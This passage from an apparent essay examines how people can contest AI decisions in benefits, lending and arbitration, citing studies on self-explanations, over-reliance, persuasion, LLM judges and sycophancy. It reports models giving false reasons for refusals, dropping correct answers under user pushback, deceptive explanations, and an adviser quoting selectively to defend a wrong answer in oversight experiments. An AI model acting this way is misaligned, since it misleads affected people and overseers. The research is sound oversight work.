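None of these experiments tested what happens when the affected person asks a follow-up question. Mayne and colleagues mention the chance to question a model over several turns as an advantage of self-explanations. But the answer to a follow-up question is another self-explanation, which can be wrong for the same reasons as the first.

Consistent answers are only weak evidence that a model's explanation is accurate, because its earlier answers are part of the input for each new one. If it has already written that a missed appointment was decisive, it can easily repeat that reason. Inconsistent answers are more informative, because a claimant who gets two incompatible reasons for the same refusal knows that at least one of them is wrong or incomplete, and can use this to demand a review.

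The wording of the question matters too, because models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Suppose 1,000 refused claimants each ask whether a particular fact, such as living with a relative, counted against them, and it did for 200. The model says yes to 90% of those 200, but also to 60% of the other 800. It has then said yes to 660 people, but the fact counted against only 180 of them (27%). That is not much higher than the 20% rate among all the claimants, so the model's agreement is very weak evidence. A neutral question such as "which facts mattered most?" would reduce this problem.

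Follow-up questions are more useful if they produce a statement that someone can test. The claimant could ask what change to her claim would have led to an approval. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines such answers by making the suggested change and checking whether the model's decision flips. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had earlier called these answers unreliable. But even an unreliable answer can be valuable here, because the agency can check it by running the model again.

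### Asking the model or rerunning the decision

Suppose a man claims unemployment benefits. Eligibility depends on savings and efforts to find a job, but not on who else lives in the claimant's home. A language model rejects his claim, and the letter gives a missed appointment as the reason. He suspects that living with his brother counted against him. When he asks, the model answers that his living situation played no role.

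The agency could instead change the fact in his file and run the decision again. Suppose it runs the model 20 times on each of five versions of his claim, with these invented results:

| Version of the claim | Approvals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As he submitted it | 2 |
| Same facts, but "shares a flat with his brother" instead of "lives with his brother" | 3 |
| He lives alone | 13 |
| He attended the appointment | 3 |
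| He lives alone and attended the appointment | 19 |

His suspicion was correct, and the model's answer was false. The appointment, which the letter gave as the reason, made almost no difference on its own. But it does matter once he lives alone, so the reason wasn't entirely invented. If the agency had changed only the appointment, it might have concluded that the appointment had no effect on the decision. Testing some facts together is important because two facts can each be enough for a refusal.

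Running each version more than once also matters. With a single run of each, the change from living with his brother to living alone would have turned a refusal into an approval only about 59% of the time. If the model approved a claim half the time whatever the facts, one rerun would give a different answer half the time and wrongly suggest that the changed fact had an effect. The 20 runs also show that the same file might have been approved on another day, which is a reason to have a person look at the claim.

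The table includes the second version because small changes in wording can affect a language model's output. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even a missing comma can do so. If the new wording had raised the approvals to 13, the agency couldn't have attributed the refusals to the brother. Changing a fact can also make a file inconsistent. If the agency changes only the line about who lives at the address, and the file still contains a letter from the brother at that address, the model may refuse the claim because the documents conflict.

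A rerun can't show whether a fact should count. That depends on the rules, as it does with counterfactual explanations of scoring models. Here the brother is irrelevant under the rules, so the man has a strong case. If the benefit depended on household income, the same 13 approvals might mean only that the model was applying the rules.

The other difficulty is knowing what to change. Nobody can test every combination of facts in a long file, and the decisive detail may be something nobody thinks of as a fact, such as the claimant's spelling. The model's own explanation can suggest what to test first, and it takes very little effort to get. It may also show that the model misread a document, an error the claimant can correct without any experiment. I would ask the model for its explanation first, then have the agency rerun the decision before relying on any answer the claimant disputes.

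The claimant can't run these tests alone. He needs the agency to have kept the exact model, the system prompt and the file, and either to run the tests or to let an independent person run them. If the agency has replaced the model since the refusal, a rerun will show how the new model would decide his claim, which may get him a better decision but won't reveal why the old model rejected it.

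## Questioning a conversational loan assistant

Even if a bank's assistant always describes accurately how the scoring model reached a refusal, an applicant who questions it could still misjudge whether the bank made a mistake. The conversation might help her find a mistake, or it might make a bad refusal sound reasonable.

### What a conversation could change

People need different things from an explanation. The woman with two recorded defaults wants to know whether the one that isn't hers changed the outcome, while someone else may want to know why his address counts. A letter short enough to read would leave out most of the possible questions. In a conversation, applicants can ask their own questions, and ask again if they don't understand the answer.

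But an assistant that answers only what people ask may never mention the false default to an applicant who asks about her income. If each answer is relevant and well written, she may think she understands the decision even though she has learned only about the parts she asked about. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. The assistant can also answer every objection with a new reason until she runs out of objections or patience.

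The bank couldn't tell from the number of complaints which of these was happening. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people, 200 of them by mistake, with these invented results:

| What applicants get | Mistaken refusals they contest | Correct refusals they contest | All challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter | 100 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 340 |
| A conversation that helps them | 150 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 230 |
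| A conversation that misleads them | 60 of 200 | 170 of 800 | 230 |

Challenges fall by a third in both conversations, and applicants might be equally satisfied with both. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which decisions are wrong and compare how often people contest the wrong ones and the right ones. They also need a group that gets the same information in writing, so they can separate the effect of conversation from the effect of getting more information.

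### The loan experiment

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment that meets much of this standard ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). The researchers recruited 306 people online and asked each to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts about each applicant, such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI system's prediction and could change their decision.

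The applications came from a public dataset, so the participants were judging other people, as a loan officer would, rather than responding to a refusal of their own.

One group saw only the prediction. The others could also explore it in one of four ways:

- A dashboard offered five kinds of explanation, including the facts that mattered most, the smallest change that would flip the prediction, and a tool for trying out different facts.
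- A menu chatbot offered the same explanations, but people got them by choosing questions from a list.
- A steering chatbot worked like the menu chatbot but also directed people to the facts they had relied on in their first decision.
- An assistant based on the language model GPT-4 let people type any question and put the explanations into its own words.

| Version | Average time | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong |
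|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 22 minutes | 74% | 62% | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 86% | 65% | 29% | 50% |
| Menu chatbot | 52 minutes | 89% | 67% | 23% | 60% |
| Steering chatbot | 45 minutes | 85% | 64% | 26% | 52% |
| Language model | 62 minutes | 89% | 63% | 11% | 48% |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. Over-reliance was worst among people using the language model, who kept a correct answer against a wrong prediction only 11% of the time, significantly less often than people using the dashboard. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

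The AI was right 70% of the time, so the average participant would have done better by always agreeing with it. A bank that cared only about average accuracy might welcome the extra agreement. But an applicant with good reason to contest a refusal is among the other 30%, and for her the important figure is how often people notice the AI's mistakes.

The researchers write in their abstract that conversation led to better understanding and more trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant. As one objective measure, they compared the facts that participants considered most important with those that had most influenced the AI. The language model's users did significantly worse on this than everyone else who got explanations, although they spent nearly three times as long on the study as people who saw only the prediction.

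The experiment doesn't show that conversation itself caused the harm. The dashboard and the menu chatbot offered the same five explanations and led to about the same over-reliance, so most of the harm seems to come from having explanations at all. The language model made things worse, but this could be due to its fluent wording, the free choice of questions, or mistakes in how it passed on the explanations. The language-model version was also a follow-up that He and colleagues hadn't included in their published plan for the study. Each participant saw only about three wrong predictions, because the AI was right 70% of the time, so the individual scores are noisy. Even so, the drop from 57% to 11% is too large to dismiss.

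These results apply most directly to the employee who reviews a refusal. If she questions the assistant before deciding whether to overturn the AI's decision, she may uphold more of its mistakes than if she had seen only its prediction. That would be a serious problem for human review, though professional loan officers might be harder to sway than people recruited online.

Reviewers may also not want to ask questions, though a refused applicant has much more reason to. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers. They often chose not to see why an AI had flagged one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation could have revealed the influence of race or gender.

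### Explanations that convince without informing

If the language model's style misled its users, a bank could instruct its assistant to write more plainly. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much style matters. They asked 320 people to predict either whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction for each of 20 cases, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

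None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. The neutral ones increased agreement with the AI most clearly, while the extremely persuasive ones seem to have put some people off. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. A plain style therefore offers little protection, since a calm, ordinary reason can be enough to make people stop checking. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to become more careful, but an applicant who accepts a wrong refusal usually never finds out that it was wrong.

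A true explanation isn't enough, either. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which American lawyers need to practise. The model was deliberately discriminatory. Using only race and gender, it predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass.

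The researchers showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about the computer scientists behind the model. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third group saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the exam results of three similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it explained how the model worked, and the researchers call such material "trust junk".

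People who saw all the information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other groups. They rated their trust in it at 25.3, compared with 16.8 among those who saw the least. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing. Of the 28 people who saw the least information, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that saw more.

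The model's accuracy figure of 93.7% is true but misleading, because predicting that everybody would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

In a conversation, an applicant could have asked whether the decision would have been different if they were of another race, and an honest answer would have immediately revealed that the model used race. But people have to suspect that race mattered before they ask about it, and irrelevant charts can make them less suspicious.

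A false verdict can do more harm when it comes with a false explanation. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it. GPT-3, an older model, wrote the reasons, and the researchers selected which ones to use.

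Wrong verdicts without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. Participants were less inclined to believe a false headline when the reason was illogical.

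The paper's title refers to another result, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is less striking than it sounds, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. The comparison between verdicts with and without a reason is better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random.

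### How much more a conversation persuades

People could not reply to the explanation in any of these three experiments. The best evidence on what a reply adds comes from politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Some people read a 200-word message by the model instead of having a conversation.

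Conversations were more persuasive than fixed messages from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The fixed messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

This may partly reflect how much people were told. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, and models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Adapting the argument to the participant's background and initial views added less than half a point on average, so personal data may be less of a danger than people fear. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of answering someone's objections, which is a different kind of tailoring.

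The claims also became less accurate as the models gave more information. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. A long list of reasons may therefore persuade a refused applicant whether or not the reasons are good.

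AI can be better than human experts at this kind of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive on social and political issues than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

There are reasons to doubt that a loan assistant would have similar effects. The political models were told to persuade, whereas a bank might tell its assistant only to explain. The applicant also wants the money, so she has a motive to look for weaknesses in the bank's case. Most people who chat about politics for a survey lack that motive. And she knows things about herself that the assistant doesn't, so it will have trouble convincing her that she defaulted on a loan she never took out.

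But if the assistant tells the applicant that people who have recently moved default twice as often, she can't check this against what she knows about her own life. I expect applicants to be fairly hard to fool about their own records and much easier to fool about the bank's statistics and rules.

People can also change their opinion on a scale without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with a chatbot first, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants found the chatbot's advice much more convincing than the human's. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences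 weren't significant.

This is only weak evidence that applicants would resist a persuasive assistant, because nobody had told the chatbot to push for a particular amount. It does show that a bank shouldn't judge its assistant by how convincing customers find it, and neither should researchers who want to know whether customers will give up a valid challenge.

### When the decision is about the person asking

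No experiment seems to have let people question an AI in conversation about a decision it made about them, where researchers knew whether the decision was right. Several studies meet some of these conditions.

Some studies ask people to imagine the situation. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) describes Jane, a 67-year-old retiree who asks a bank's chatbot why it refused her a loan to renovate her home. Participants rated six styles of explanation across scenarios like this one, and the style they valued depended on the situation and the person. Because Jane is fictional, the study could not test whether an explanation would help her get the loan. In six experiments reported by HKUST (2026), more than 2,500 people imagined themselves in workplace roles. They accepted negative judgements more readily from AI than from humans because they saw AI as less emotional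 and more impartial. If real loan applicants react the same way, they may be too slow to contest a refusal.

People say they want to be able to challenge decisions. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hypothetical hiring systems. They were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system if they could have a human re-review a rejection, and 12.8 points more likely if it gave a meaningful explanation. Yet they valued the appeal no more when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejected 10%. Job seekers may value an appeal partly as a sign of respect, so its popularity is little evidence that it corrects mistakes.

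In other experiments, people received a decision about themselves but could not argue with it. Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making*, allocated course topics to 329 people. Their reactions depended on whether they liked the result, not on whether they thought a human or an AI had chosen it. Gemalmaz and Yin (2024), in *Understanding Decision Subjects’ Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, let people stop dealing with a model or invest in improving their qualifications, which is recourse rather than contestation.

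The nearest real case comes from a programming course at a Turkish university. Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul (2025), in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*, used language models to grade about 850 exam papers. Students submitted 185 written appeals. A language model answered them and changed the grade in 137 cases (74%). The average grade across all appeals rose from about 22 to 34 out of 100.

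Like refused applicants, these students cared about the outcome and knew what they had meant by their answers. But each wrote one objection and got one reply, which is less than a conversation. More importantly, nobody independently checked whether the new grades were better than the old ones. *My Grade is Wrong!* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a language model correctly graded an essay at level 1, then raised the grade to level 2 after the student simply insisted that the rubric was wrong and the arguments were strong. The 137 changes could therefore include many corrected mistakes, many undeserved concessions, or both.

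Winning most of the appeals didn't make the system popular. In an end-of-course survey, 43 of 49 students opposed using it again, and none thought it was better than human grading.

Without a study that combines a personal stake, a real conversation and a known right answer, we can't say whether an assistant would lead wrongly refused applicants to contest more or less often. We can't assume the 11% from the loan experiment applies to them, because they have knowledge and motives that those participants lacked, but may also be tired, embarrassed or afraid of annoying a bank they still need.

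A suitable experiment would not be very difficult to run. Researchers could pay people for a short writing task and have an AI reject some of the work, with half of the rejections deliberately wrong. Some people would get the reasons in a letter and others would get the same reasons in a conversation. Everyone could then contest their rejection, earning a bonus if it was wrong and losing a little money if it was right. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards and pay everyone whose work the AI had wrongly rejected, including those it had persuaded not to contest the decision.

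## Language models judging competing arguments

An applicant who contests a refusal needs somebody to rule on her objection. A language model could do this in seconds and at very little cost. But applicants and banks would then try to persuade the model, as the chatbots in the political experiments tried to persuade people.

A fair judge has to be open to persuasion, because a right to be heard is worthless if nothing the applicant says can change the verdict. But a judge who sides with whoever argues best is also unfair. The woman with two recorded defaults should be able to win by producing a letter from the hospital, but not by describing her stay better than another applicant who was also in hospital.

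### An experiment with split appeal decisions

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much models' verdicts depend on who is arguing. They used hard cases because a competent judge should decide an easy one correctly whatever the advocates write. The cases were 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

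GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, and each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The researchers tested 20 language models as judges, counting the same model with more or less reasoning as separate judges. Each judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so no advocate had better cases than the others. If only the facts and the law had mattered, each advocate would have won about half the time.

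For any two advocates, the researchers calculate:

pairwise persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won, out of n. If one advocate wins 130 of 200 trials and the other wins 70, the score is 60/400, or 0.15. The stronger advocate's win rate is 65%, which is 15 points above 50%. The score runs from 0, when both win equally often, to 0.5, when one wins every time.

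A score of 0.15 means that a party wins 30 percentage points more often with the stronger advocate than with the weaker one. Suppose the 200 trials are disputes between applicants and banks, and the stronger advocate represents the applicant in 100 of them and the bank in the other 100. It could reach 130 wins by winning 60 cases for applicants and 70 for banks. Applicants would then win 60% of the time with the stronger advocate and 30% with the weaker one, a gap that is always twice the score.

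In the experiment, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time. At 90%, swapping advocates would change a party's chance of winning by 80 percentage points.

These figures depend on the choice of advocates, whom the researchers picked because they differed in persuasiveness. The measure also counts a lead by either advocate, so chance alone pushes it above zero. With about 100 trials for each pair, a judge choosing at random would score 0.04 on average. The lowest average scores, around 0.08, therefore probably overstate those judges' persuadability, although all the results were statistically significant.

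### Why a low score can be bad news

The score doesn't distinguish a judge that has formed its own view of the cases from one that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. A judge that found for the bank in all 200 disputes because it considered the bank right would give each advocate 100 wins and score 0. A judge that tossed a coin would also score close to 0.

Suttle and Lillis therefore ran two further tests. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments and checked whether the verdict changed. In the other, they asked each judge to decide a case without any arguments, then gave it one argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. They presented this argument either in a fresh prompt or as a reply to the judge's earlier decision. The table gives the results for four of the judges.

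| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Changed its view after one argument in a fresh prompt | Changed its view after the same argument as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 62% | 14% | 19% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

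GPT-5-nano had the lowest average persuadability of all 20 judges, but only because it couldn't identify the better of two arguments. Its verdict changed in 58% of cases when the order of the arguments was reversed, compared with about 50% expected from a coin toss. It was also swayed by most one-sided arguments. GPT-5.1 had a similar win rate but was much more consistent in the other tests, so its verdicts probably did reflect independent judgment.

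Reversing the order of the parties changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured either the party that came first or the one that came second. For the other 12, the changes could have come from the order or from ordinary randomness.

Suttle and Lillis attribute most of the changes to the order, which seems right for some judges but not all. Without arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer to a case 97% of the time, so two of its answers to the same question would differ at most 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03), far less than the 18% in the table. But GPT-5.1 gave its usual answer only 89% of the time. Two of its answers could differ up to 20% of the time even in the same order, so randomness alone may explain its 14%.

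Either explanation is bad for the losing party, because neither has anything to do with the law. An agency could run every case with the arguments in both orders and send it to a person if the verdicts differ. With GPT-5.1, it would send about 140 cases in 1,000. This check wouldn't catch cases where the better-written argument wins in both orders.

### Whether content or style wins

If the stronger advocates won by making the same points as the weaker ones more elegantly, the judges were rewarding style. But the stronger advocates may have found legal points that the weaker ones missed, in which case the judges were right to listen and may have made better decisions as a result.

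To separate these, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against itself. One version received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, and the other received only the facts and the legal question. They tested two advocates with four judges each, and the version with the lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight contests. It won between 56% and 68% of the time when the advocate was GPT-4o, the weaker of the two, and between 51% and 59% when it was GPT-5.1. Only one of the eight differences was significant on its own, but it is unlikely that all eight would favor the same version by chance.

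The judges were also generally more persuadable on American law than on Irish law. Models probably know more American law, which would help them recognise a good legal argument. If the judges had responded only to style, the country should have made little difference. But the differences were significant in fewer than a third of the comparisons, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The content of the arguments therefore has some influence, but the researchers can't say how much. The number of arguments also influenced some judges. The four Qwen judges tended to favour the advocate who made more, and the two Gemini 3 Pro judges favoured the one who made fewer. Neither preference has an obvious legal justification.

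Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and picked the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest, so the model judges seem to respond to something the graduates didn't think important.

The graduates are a poor benchmark, however, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs. Their kappa was 0.116, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suttle and Lillis didn't test senior lawyers or judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models are easier to sway than the people they might replace.

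### Objecting to a model in conversation

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, becomes a problem when only one side argues. In a hearing with two sides, the model has no single user to agree with. But an applicant who objects to the chatbot that refused her is the only one arguing, unless the bank also presents its case to the model.

The last two columns of the table show how much a model's response to an argument can depend on where the argument appears. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when it read the argument in a fresh prompt, and 55% of the time when the same argument came as a reply to its own decision. The other Claude judges showed the same pattern, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy. GPT-5.1, however, was less likely to change its answer when it had already given a decision. An applicant's chances could therefore depend on which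 company's model the bank had bought.

Changing one's mind about a hard case isn't necessarily a mistake, since both sides have good arguments. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) used multiple-choice questions that had known answers but on which two models disagreed. In one setting, the first model received the second model's answer and full reasoning as an objection from the user. In the other, it saw both answers side by side and was asked to pick the more accurate one.

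Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often in conversation than when they judged the two answers neutrally, and most of the differences were significant. When Llama 3.3 70B had been right, it gave up its answer 80% of the time in conversation and 43% of the time as a neutral judge. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 24% and 13%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which changed its answer more often as a neutral judge.

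Kim and Khashabi also varied the wording of the objection. The table shows averages for the eight models.

| How the model met the rival answer | Right answers it gave up | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% |
| Objection with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Formal objection without reasons | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
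| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

At the rates in the last row, the model would accept most objections, right or wrong. A good judge should correct wrong answers much more often than it gives up right ones, but here the gap is only 17 points, compared with about 25 when the model saw both answers side by side. A bank could not tolerate either set of rates for long. If 1,000 refused applicants objected and 200 of them were right, the model would correct 186 mistakes and reverse 606 sound decisions at the rates in the last row. At the side-by-side rates, it would correct 111 mistakes and reverse 248 sound decisions.

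Tone may not explain the whole difference between the formal and casual objections. Only the formal ones asked the model to consider its earlier analysis. A model might also treat "The answer should be C" as an instruction rather than a claim to assess.

### Newer models

The models that Kim and Khashabi tested are now old, and newer ones resist a simple objection much better. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a small test of whether models retract an answer when the user pushes back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano never did, and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever did. The researchers concluded that the test had become too easy to tell models apart.

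Language models are still often sycophantic in longer conversations. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models over several turns, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Under ordinary instructions, they failed through sycophancy in 26% to 64% of conversations, and five of the eight failed in roughly half or more. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) used questions about images to compare single exchanges with longer ones. Gemini 3 Flash gave sycophantic answers to 26% of questions about pathology images in a single exchange and 86% over several turns. For mathematics problems, the rate rose from 23% to 39%.

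In *FIGS*, a short instruction to prioritise accuracy cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. The models also became colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the test for coldness 42% of the time, up from 6%.

A bank could avoid this trade-off by using one model to talk to applicants and another to rule on their objections. The second model would receive the applicant's points and the bank's in the same format, outside any conversation in which it might favor the person it was talking to. The applicant should first be able to check that her points are stated accurately.

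### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association already has AI assess arguments from two sides and lets the parties check the AI's summaries. The association runs arbitrations, private proceedings in which the parties usually agree to be bound by an outsider's ruling. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that could be settled on documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) called it the first from a major arbitration institution. The AI arbitrator now handles commercial disputes too.

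Both sides must agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), filing a claim costs $2,500. The claimant has ten working days to submit arguments and evidence, the other side has ten to respond, and the claimant then has ten to reply. The association's web page *AI Arbitrator* describes what happens to these documents.

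| Stage | What the parties can do | What the human arbitrator does |
|---|---|---|
| The AI summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal sources | Confirm or correct the summaries | Can step in if needed |
| The AI summarises the whole case, with the key issues and a timeline | Comment on the summary | Considers the comments |
| The AI analyses the key issues | Nothing, because they don't see the analysis | Gives feedback on the analysis |
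| The AI drafts an award, meaning a ruling with brief reasons | Nothing, because they don't see the draft | Approves, edits or rewrites it, then signs it |
| The parties receive the award | Ask within ten working days for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors | Corrects such errors but can't change the ruling on the claims |

The early stages are useful. If the AI gives the wrong date for the end of a building job, the builder can correct the date before anyone relies on it. Few of the people in the earlier cases had that chance. CK, for instance, saw neither her score nor the reasons for it before the phone company turned her down.

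But the parties can correct only the AI's account of what they said, not its reasoning. Suppose the AI misreads a clause about bad weather and so decides that a delay broke the contract. The builder first learns of this from the award, when it is too late to reply. In both of its welfare rulings, the U.S. Supreme Court valued the chance to address the decision-maker's actual doubts, which the builder doesn't get. If the association showed both parties the analysis a few days before the award, they could point out such errors. That would also give the better advocate another chance to persuade, but leaving a misread clause uncorrected seems the greater danger.

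The association is not entirely consistent about who decides. Under its rules, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, validates and finalises. Its page *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* says that the AI doesn't make case decisions and that a human always decides the outcome. In practice, who decides depends on how often arbitrators change the AI's draft. They have more authority than Uber's Kraków reviewers seem to have used, but they read a complete, reasoned ruling before they write their own. In the loan experiment, people who saw an AI's explanations upheld more of its mistakes.

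The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% but doesn't say on that page how often arbitrators change the AI's draft. The law firm Travers Smith wrote that parties would be interested to know whether human review had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. A party that never sees the draft can't find out. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitration award for over-reliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such over-reliance without obvious signs such as invented facts.

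If a bank copied this process for loan refusals, applicants would be in a very different position from the parties to an arbitration. Those parties both chose the AI, and a building firm can usually afford $2,500 and someone to write its submission. A refused applicant would not have chosen the bank's model or the form of the appeal, and she would probably write her objection herself.

### Who gains if better arguments win

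Parties that argue often can learn what works. A bank that answers thousands of objections can compare the wording of the replies that won with that of the replies that lost, while an applicant may argue only once in her life. Parties may also be able to practise on a simulation of the judge. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator for construction disputes, which gives one party a simulated decision based on the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator. A builder who learns that he would probably lose may settle, which saves everyone money. But a firm could also rewrite its submission until the simulated decision went in its favour before filing it.

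Confident people also have an advantage. In Kim and Khashabi's results, a hesitant objection to a wrong answer succeeded 65% of the time, while a flat assertion against a right answer succeeded 76% of the time. If the same pattern held for refused applicants, a confident person with no case would do better than a hesitant person with a good one. Newer models may be less easily swayed by confidence, but a bank should check this before relying on one.

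Human judges probably favour good advocates as well, which is one reason people pay for lawyers. Suttle and Lillis say that how much of this to tolerate is a political question, especially where it affects "less able subjects". The answer should depend partly on what would happen without the model. Suppose a bank currently ignores all objections, and a model would correct 60% of the mistakes that articulate applicants contest but only 30% of those that others contest. The model would be unfair, but both groups would be better off with it. This argument fails when what is at stake is scarce. If a council has 50 flats and the model gives one to somebody who argues well but doesn't qualify, a family that does qualify stays on the waiting list.

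A bank could narrow the gap by giving every refused applicant a list of objections that have succeeded before, since the weaker advocate seemed to gain most from seeing the real lawyers' arguments. An AI tool that argues for the applicant could go further. The judging model could also ask everyone the same questions, such as whether anything unusual caused a default, so that the woman who was in hospital would not have to guess that her illness mattered.

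A bank or regulator can also measure how much writing style affects a model's decisions before using it as a judge. It could take 200 objections, write a well-written and a clumsy version of each with the same facts and arguments, and have the model judge both several times. If the well-written versions won more often, the model would be rewarding style. The split appeals can't show this as clearly because the advocates also differed in content, so the judges may have had good reason to prefer some of them.

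## Questioning one AI adviser or hearing two debate

A refused applicant who questions a bank's assistant hears only one side of her case. If a second AI argued for her, she and anyone reviewing the refusal could compare two accounts of the same evidence. Researchers have tested both arrangements, mainly to find out how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In a consultancy, the judge questions a single AI adviser instructed to defend one answer, right or wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone who questions a language model about its answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

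### One question in both formats

In the best-known experiments, the judge has to answer a question about a short science-fiction story that only the advisers can read. In a made-up example, a pilot called Mara lands on a deserted moon, and the judge has to decide whether she landed because she is looking for her brother, which is the right answer, or because she is running out of fuel.

A single adviser told to defend the wrong answer quotes the line "The needle had sunk to a quarter." Software confirms that this line is in the story. The judge asks whether anything else suggests that fuel is low, and the adviser quotes a genuine line about the long way home. It leaves out a later passage in which Mara remembers that the gauge is broken and the tanks are full. The judge would have to ask whether the gauge works to find that passage, and she has no reason to ask.

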